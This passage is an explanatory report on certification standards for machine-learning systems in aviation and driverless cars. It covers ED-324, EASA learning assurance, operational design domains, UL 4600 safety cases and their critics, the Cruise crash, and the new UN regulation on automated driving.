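The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If 30 of the 3,000 images show fog, the bound for fog alone is about 10%. If the manufacturer starts selling the car in a region where half of all driving is in fog, the overall failure rate could be close to 5%, and the original test would not have revealed it. Using German images for a UK vehicle raises the same concern, because after the foreign signs are removed, the remaining ones are still on the right-hand side of the road rather than the left.

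A deliberately difficult verification set, like the one in the BSI example, is good at exposing weaknesses, but its failure rate is not the rate on the road. To estimate the rate on the road, engineers would have to weight each condition by how often it occurs, and they have the fewest images of the rare conditions.

### ED-324 and the machine learning constituent

Aviation has no published counterpart to ISO/PAS 8800. The joint SAE and EUROCAE committee that described the gap in 2021 has been writing one, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. The draft covers aircraft and air traffic management, and leaves DO-178C in place for ordinary software.

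SAE International and EUROCAE's draft *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) introduces a new unit, the machine learning constituent, which it defines as a bounded set of one or more trained models together with the data processing they need to run. For the runway detector, it would include the network and the code that resizes each camera image. Engineers assure the set as a single entity, with objectives that depend on how serious a failure would be.

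The first issue of ED-324 covers only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service. It applies only up to development assurance level (DAL) C, so a company cannot use it when the safety assessment calls for level A or B. This rules out a runway detector that guides an automatic landing. The first issue also leaves out human factors and information security.

The committee's slides describe a deployed model as ordinary software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. They also equate safety in machine learning with performance at agreed thresholds and accepted levels of error. Both statements can be true only if a "correct" model may give some wrong answers. This differs considerably from DO-178C, under which a wrong output normally means someone made a mistake.

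EASA's approach, which it calls learning assurance, assures a trained model by controlling its data and training and measuring its performance. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, compares this with the American approach. EASA's guidance includes an objective to put numerical bounds on how well a model will generalise to new inputs. Engineers can use theory as well as tests to set these bounds, although theoretical bounds for large networks are usually very loose.

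The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects. The agency and Collins Aerospace agreed on a method of compliance for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The function is level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice.

### How the operational design domain reached aviation

The ODD came from road vehicles, where engineers needed to state the limits of automated driving. SAE International included the term in its classification of driving automation in 2016, and ISO published a standard structure for ODDs, ISO 34503, in 2023. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) credits the automotive industry with developing the idea, which shipping, railways and aviation then adapted.

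EASA renamed the operating conditions of the whole system the "operational domain" and keeps "ODD" for the conditions in which the machine learning constituent must work. For the runway detector, the operational domain might list airports, visibility and times of day. The constituent's ODD would give finer details, such as image brightness, viewing angle and the size of a person in pixels. It would also state how often different values occur, because engineers use the ODD to decide which data to collect and whether a dataset is representative.

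EASA expects developers to trace the parameters of the ODD back to the operational domain where they can. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) describes this step as less well understood than the equivalent step in conventional aircraft development. An error in this step is serious because testing may not reveal it. If the ODD leaves out wet runways, for example, the training and test data may leave them out too.

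### Present status

ED-324 has taken longer than its committee planned. SAE's first ballot drew about 1,800 comments by April 2025, and in August 2025 the committee aimed to publish the document in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's WG-114 page still listed it as a draft, with a target of 31 December. A study of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, is due in June 2027.

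EASA is writing rules in parallel and published its first proposal on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal covers unsupervised as well as supervised learning, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), so it is broader than ED-324. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet published its responses as of September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

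In June 2026 EASA also released a draft third issue of its concept paper, which guides companies until rules exist. The draft adds guidance on reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent. Comments were due by 12 August.

ISO moved ISO/PAS 8800 to stage 90.92, "to be revised", on 10 February 2026. It abandoned two preliminary projects to revise the document in parts, apparently in favour of the full ISO 8800 series.

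### Should there be a ceiling?

The scope of ISO/PAS 8800 sets no upper limit on ASIL. Its introduction describes the guidance as relevant to all uses of AI to which engineers can foreseeably allocate safety requirements. The guidance therefore covers a pedestrian detector at ASIL D, although aviation's draft ED-324 would exclude a neural network whose failure would be comparably dangerous.

The case for aviation's ceiling rests on the limits of the available evidence. At levels A and B, DO-178C relies on detailed traceability and code coverage, neither of which works for a neural network. Performance tests cannot replace them, because no feasible number of failure-free trials could demonstrate a rate near one failure in a billion hours. The committee also cites the technology's novelty as a reason for caution. Aviation loses relatively little by waiting, since aircraft already fly with conventional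 software and trained pilots in the most critical roles.

But a ceiling based on severity takes little account of how much the aircraft depends on the network. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that EASA, which also excludes levels A and B for now, allows no reduction in level merely because a network is one part of a larger system. Some designs can limit the effect of a network's errors. Werner and colleagues describe a collision-avoidance system whose tables of precalculated advice are too large for certified aircraft computers. Neural networks can compress the tables but introduce errors, so researchers have proposed a hybrid design that saves memory and still guarantees correct data. A ceiling could rule out this design even though engineers can check every entry against the original table.

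This argument helps the car industry less, because there is no original table of pedestrians. Carmakers also object on more practical grounds that a strict ceiling would come close to banning driverless cars. Without a driver, failing to brake for a pedestrian is rated ASIL D, and no conventional program recognises pedestrians well enough to replace the network. ISO 26262 does let engineers split an ASIL D requirement between two sufficiently independent elements, each developed to ASIL B. A camera network and a separate radar system might qualify. Two networks trained on the same images probably would not, because both could miss the same pedestrian in a dark coat.

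Aviation's ceiling seems right for now, provided the committee allows designs whose errors engineers can fully contain. The absence of a ceiling for cars is defensible, but it means that safety relies heavily on the assurance argument. A manufacturer could present a few thousand clean images in support of an ASIL D function, and reviewers would have to recognize how weak that evidence is.

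## The safety case: UL 4600 and products without a driver

A safety case consists of claims about a system, evidence such as test results, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claims. Reviewers need the argument because they can judge a few thousand clean test images only if they know what the manufacturer thinks the images prove. Engineers divide each broad claim into narrower ones until they can support each one directly with evidence, as Wagner and Carlan (2024) explain in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*. The reasoning is usually inductive, so even good evidence makes the top claim probable rather than certain.

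Safety cases are older than driverless cars. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces them to British industrial disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988.

### A safety case for the pedestrian detector

Suppose a driverless car carries the camera detector and a separate radar, and its ODD is city streets in daylight. The manufacturer's top claim is that the car poses no unreasonable risk to people crossing in front of it. A very short safety case might look like this:

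| Claim | Evidence | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| The camera misses at most 0.1% of pedestrians | No misses in 3,000 unrelated street scenes | The 95% upper bound is about 3/3,000 |
| The radar misses at most 1% of pedestrians | No misses in 300 independent trials | The 95% upper bound is about 3/300 |
| Both miss the same person at most once in 100,000 times | The two results above | The sensors work in different ways, so their misses are independent and the rates multiply |
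| The car stops in time if either sensor reports a person | Braking tests at every permitted speed | Both sensors report people from far enough away |

The claim that parked cars can hide a child from both sensors at once would defeat this case. If the radar misses half of the people that the camera misses, the combined rate is one in 2,000, or fifty times the figure in the table. The test results are still correct, but there is no longer any reason to multiply them. Hawkins calls this kind of challenge undercutting, because it breaks the link between the evidence and the conclusion. A rebuttal is direct evidence that the top claim is false, such as the car hitting a dummy on a test track.

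DO-178C prescribes the reviews and tests a team must complete, and a team can meet every objective without explaining why the result is safe. In a safety case, the developer must give that explanation, and a reviewer can challenge it. ISO 26262 falls between the two approaches. It requires a safety case, but according to Wagner and Carlan, this mainly compiles the documents that the prescribed activities produce.

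### Topics and prompts instead of designs and pass marks

UL 4600 grew out of a talk that Wagner gave at an Underwriters Laboratories event in April 2018, a month after the Tempe crash. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University became its lead technical contributor. In *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, Koopman told Mobility Engineering that UL 4600 standardizes the safety case rather than the product.

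The standard lists topics that every safety case must address, such as risk analysis, data integrity, testing and maintenance. It does not tell a company which sensors to use. UL states in its summary that the standard also does not set pass marks or an acceptable level of risk.

Most of UL 4600's nearly 300 pages consist of "prompt elements", lists of things a team might overlook. Each requirement has its own list, graded from mandatory down to recommended. The prompts include lightning striking a moving vehicle and black tyre marks on a freshly paved black road. Koopman describes them as "Did you think of that?" questions and says that a company only has to address those relevant to its product. The lists record known pitfalls, and the standard warns that they are incomplete.

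A company cannot resolve a problem just by declaring it outside the ODD. In an example from UL (2023), a manufacturer may exclude snow, but its safety case must still cover unforecast snowfall. The manufacturer might argue that the car can stop safely in its lane, and show that snow is rare enough in the city where the car operates for the occasional stop to be an acceptable risk.

The company then assesses its own safety case, and an independent assessor checks it. UL 4600 allows this assessor to be an employee of the company, though Koopman encourages companies to hire an outside firm.

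### Checking the argument after launch

UL 4600 also calls for field data that can show when a claim has stopped being true. Engineers attach safety performance indicators, each with a threshold, to the claims so they can detect when one is wrong despite the evidence that supported it before launch.

Wagner and Carlan distinguish lagging indicators, such as crashes and near hits, from leading indicators, such as sensor faults and missed detections. For the pedestrian detector, a useful leading indicator would be how often the radar reports a person-sized object that the camera missed. If this happens more often than the safety case allows, the company has to find out why and may have to ground the fleet while it does. But this indicator doesn't count people whom both sensors miss, and they are the people in the claim that defeats the case. The company might learn about them only from a near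 hit or a crash.

Researchers are still working out which leading indicators predict crashes. A European Commission paper from October 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, tested two of them on recorded driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The better one, the distance to the vehicle ahead, scored 0.883, which means it would rank a crash as riskier than a stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even with that good score, most alarms from such an indicator would be false because crashes are so rare.

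### What UL 4600 assumes about machine learning and people

UL 4600 assumes that some of the vehicle's components will sometimes be wrong. Its scope explicitly covers the effects of inaccurate, incomplete or biased data, including machine learning training data. It also includes misleading sensor readings, imprecise simulations, and changes in the world after launch, such as new kinds of object on the road.

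One example in the scope text is a fire where a crowd has spilled into the street, hoses are on the ground, traffic lights are out and injured people are calling for driverless taxis. The company only has to argue that the risk is acceptable even though such things happen. The car need not provide full service, and a safe refusal to drive may be enough.

UL 4600's other major assumption is that nobody will step in. A company cannot count on an alert driver to reduce risk, whereas under ISO 26262 a driver's ability to control a hazard can lower its ASIL. This assumption suits a car with no steering wheel, but many driverless services still have staff who help the cars remotely. UL 4600 covers whether the car responds properly to a remote operator's commands, but not whether remote driving is safe overall, because that depends on a human. A company with a complete UL 4600 safety case could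 therefore still need a separate safety argument for its remote operations.

### The 2022 and 2023 editions

The second edition, published in March 2022, revised the requirements for safety cases, hazards, assessment, sensors and object tracking. UL also lists a new requirement that occupants or authorised operators be able to get out safely whenever they ask. In 2020 UL expected to update the standard about once a year, but the 2023 edition, which includes trucking examples, was still UL's most recent in June 2026.

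### The objection that people find the evidence they look for

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is the best-known critic of this approach. Leveson criticised it in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, a 2011 working paper that MIT archived in 2016. The main concern is confirmation bias, because a team that sets out to argue that its product is safe will tend to collect evidence for that claim and overlook evidence against it. According to Hawkins, Leveson also objects that teams often write the safety case after the design is finished, when it can no longer change anything, and that it becomes a paperwork exercise.

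Critics and defenders of safety cases both cite the loss of a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, which killed everyone on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* treats the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the loss. Hawkins quotes Haddon-Cave's finding that a properly prepared safety case would have saved the aircraft.

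These readings are compatible. A bad safety case is worse than none because it reassures people, and a good one might have found the danger. The disagreement is over how often companies produce good ones. Hawkins, who supports safety cases, concedes that there are many more examples of ineffective use than of good practice. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, is more pessimistic and cites research suggesting that a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to write.

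Leveson's *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* also pointed to much higher accident rates in some industries that use safety cases, such as offshore oil. Wilkinson's review of the paper singled this out as a "bold statement". The higher rates are weak evidence against safety cases, since drilling at sea would be dangerous under any system of regulation. A fair test would compare the same industry with and without safety cases.

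Habli, Alexander and Hawkins accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern but reject the premise that teams write safety cases only at the end. Ladkin (2014) questioned whether the alternative is any better, asking in the mailing-list discussion *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* why the engineers who approve aircraft designs for the FAA would not have the same bias. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a post on the same list, reported that some companies present identical cases for the same equipment under both systems, with no sign of a systematic difference.

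That is anecdotal, but the question is fair. Someone ticking off a list of objectives can also see what they expect to see. One advantage of a list is that the author cannot leave out an inconvenient item. UL 4600's prompts provide some of the same protection, at least against pitfalls that someone has already written down.

Hawkins proposes a more active remedy. After writing each level of the argument, the team looks for reasons why it might be wrong before writing the next. In the example of an insulin pump, the claim that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use" begins as a proposal to investigate. Independent reviewers come in later. This seems a good answer to the bias, as long as the team has the time and the freedom to report what it finds.

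### Can a weak product pass?

Without pass marks, a company could choose a lenient threshold, write a thorough argument that its mediocre car meets it, and have an employee sign off on the result. Koopman replies that the industry has not settled on one technology or one way of testing it, so a standard should be flexible about the design but strict about the explanation. He also says that "acceptably safe" means a low rate of losses and can never mean zero.

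Testing before launch could not settle the matter either. US drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so a company would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its car does at least as well. Wagner and Carlan therefore base the launch decision on testing, engineering rigour, safety culture and feedback from the road, an approach they take from earlier work by Koopman and Wagner.

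This is a good reason not to demand a proven fatality rate in advance, but a much weaker reason to have no pass marks at all. A test with a child-sized dummy between parked cars would take an afternoon and could expose the flaw in the safety case above. UL left such requirements to future standards for particular products.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over, dragging her about six metres. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the car had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, which led it to pull over when it should have stayed where it was. Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month to change this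 behaviour.

Cruise did not publish a full safety case, so the crash is not evidence of whether UL 4600 works, but it does show how the bias could operate. Anyone defending the claim "after a minor collision, the car is safer at the side of the road" would easily find support, because a car stopped in a traffic lane could cause a second crash. Someone trying to disprove the claim would have to ask whether a person might be under the car.

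On this point the crash supports Leveson's diagnosis, but it gives little support for prescribed activities as the remedy. A team could trace a requirement to pull over after a side collision through design, code and tests, reach full coverage, and still build a car that drags someone. A pass mark for collisions would not have helped much either, because a human driver caused the first impact. A prompt about people trapped under the vehicle would have been directly relevant and easy to include, if somebody had thought to write it.

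Cruise's conduct afterwards is harder for defenders of UL 4600 to answer. In November 2024 the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report that left out the dragging. UL 4600's assessment and field data both depend on the company reporting honestly. An assessor on the company's payroll would have been badly placed to insist on honest reporting, so the option of an in-house assessor looks like the weakest part of the standard.

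### Links with the ISO standards

UL 4600 lets a company use work done under ISO 26262 as evidence but doesn't require conformity to it. Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues, in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019, later revised), found that UL 4600 maps only partly to ISO 26262, to some clauses on hardware in Part 5 and on change management in Part 8. These clauses don't cover how to develop a neural network.

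The assurance argument in ISO/PAS 8800 could form one branch of a UL 4600 safety case for the whole vehicle. ISO need not have borrowed the idea from UL, because ISO 26262 already required a safety case in 2011.

In April 2025 ISO published ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*. It covers Level 3 cars, which drive themselves but may ask a person to take over, and Level 4 cars, which need nobody to take over within their ODD. Its contents list includes a description of the safety case, an annex on AI, and a clause on defining acceptable risk, with examples of numerical criteria. UL 4600 gives no figures for acceptable risk. ISO has listed the document for revision since December 2025.

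*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026), a paper for SAE's April congress, takes the structure of claims and evidence from UL 4600 and the design principles, risk criteria and validation metrics from ISO/TS 5083. The combination makes sense because each document supplies something the other lacks. But the paper applies it to Levels 3 to 5, and at Level 3 safety depends on a person taking over in time. Under UL 4600, an assessor can fault a car that promises ten seconds' warning and gives three. The standard doesn't cover whether ten seconds is enough, so a Level 3 manufacturer needs evidence on that from elsewhere.

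### The UN regulation on automated driving

Regulators have now adopted the safety case as well. On 24 June 2026 the vehicle regulation forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) approved the first global rules for automated driving systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One version, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. The other, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is for countries, including the United States, that turn such texts into their own law.

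The draft global regulation requires manufacturers to submit a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence showing that the system is free from unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Manufacturers also need an audited safety management system, credible tests and continued monitoring on the road. The minutes in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) confirm that the drafts rely more on these than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". The benchmark is the performance of a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), but the draft sets no numerical threshold for it.

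The rules go further than UL 4600 on oversight. Government authorities can audit the manufacturer and demand more tests, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), so the decision doesn't rest with an assessor whom the company employs. Foretellix's *Making Sense of the Standards in AV* adds that manufacturers must show how much of the ODD their tests covered. Foretellix sells tools for measuring this and helped to draft the rules, so it has an interest in stressing the point. Still, a reviewer can learn more about a neural network from this kind of coverage than from code coverage.

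Under a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, countries have six months to object to Regulation No. 185. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will take effect at the end of January 2027. That is later than UN News expected when it reported that the rules would take effect within about a month of the vote.

The details are still changing. In a paper for an October 2026 meeting, the United Kingdom pointed out that some requirements have no matching assessment provision. Japan proposed reviewing end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to driving decisions. Such a model is hard to fit into a safety case like the one above because it has no separate detector to make a claim about.

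### Who uses UL 4600, and whether any law requires it

It is hard for outsiders to tell who uses UL 4600, because conformity earns no special certificate and a company may choose not to announce it. Argo AI, Aurora, Intel, Nissan and Uber all had people on the panel that approved the first edition. Uber's self-driving unit had published its own safety case framework in July 2019, before UL 4600 came out, and contributed its experience to the standard. Even so, Uber's head of safety said in 2020 that anybody picking up the standard "has work to do". Helping to write the standard does not amount to declaring that a vehicle conforms to it.

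UL 4600 remains voluntary. The UN rules make a safety case compulsory in countries that apply them, but a manufacturer can build one without following UL 4600. An EU regulation already requires documentation showing that an automated driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks. The UN rules have no automatic effect in the United States, and Sidley thinks the country "almost certainly will not" adopt them. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance. The updated version may include a chapter on safety cases, and the agency is taking comments until 31 July 2027.
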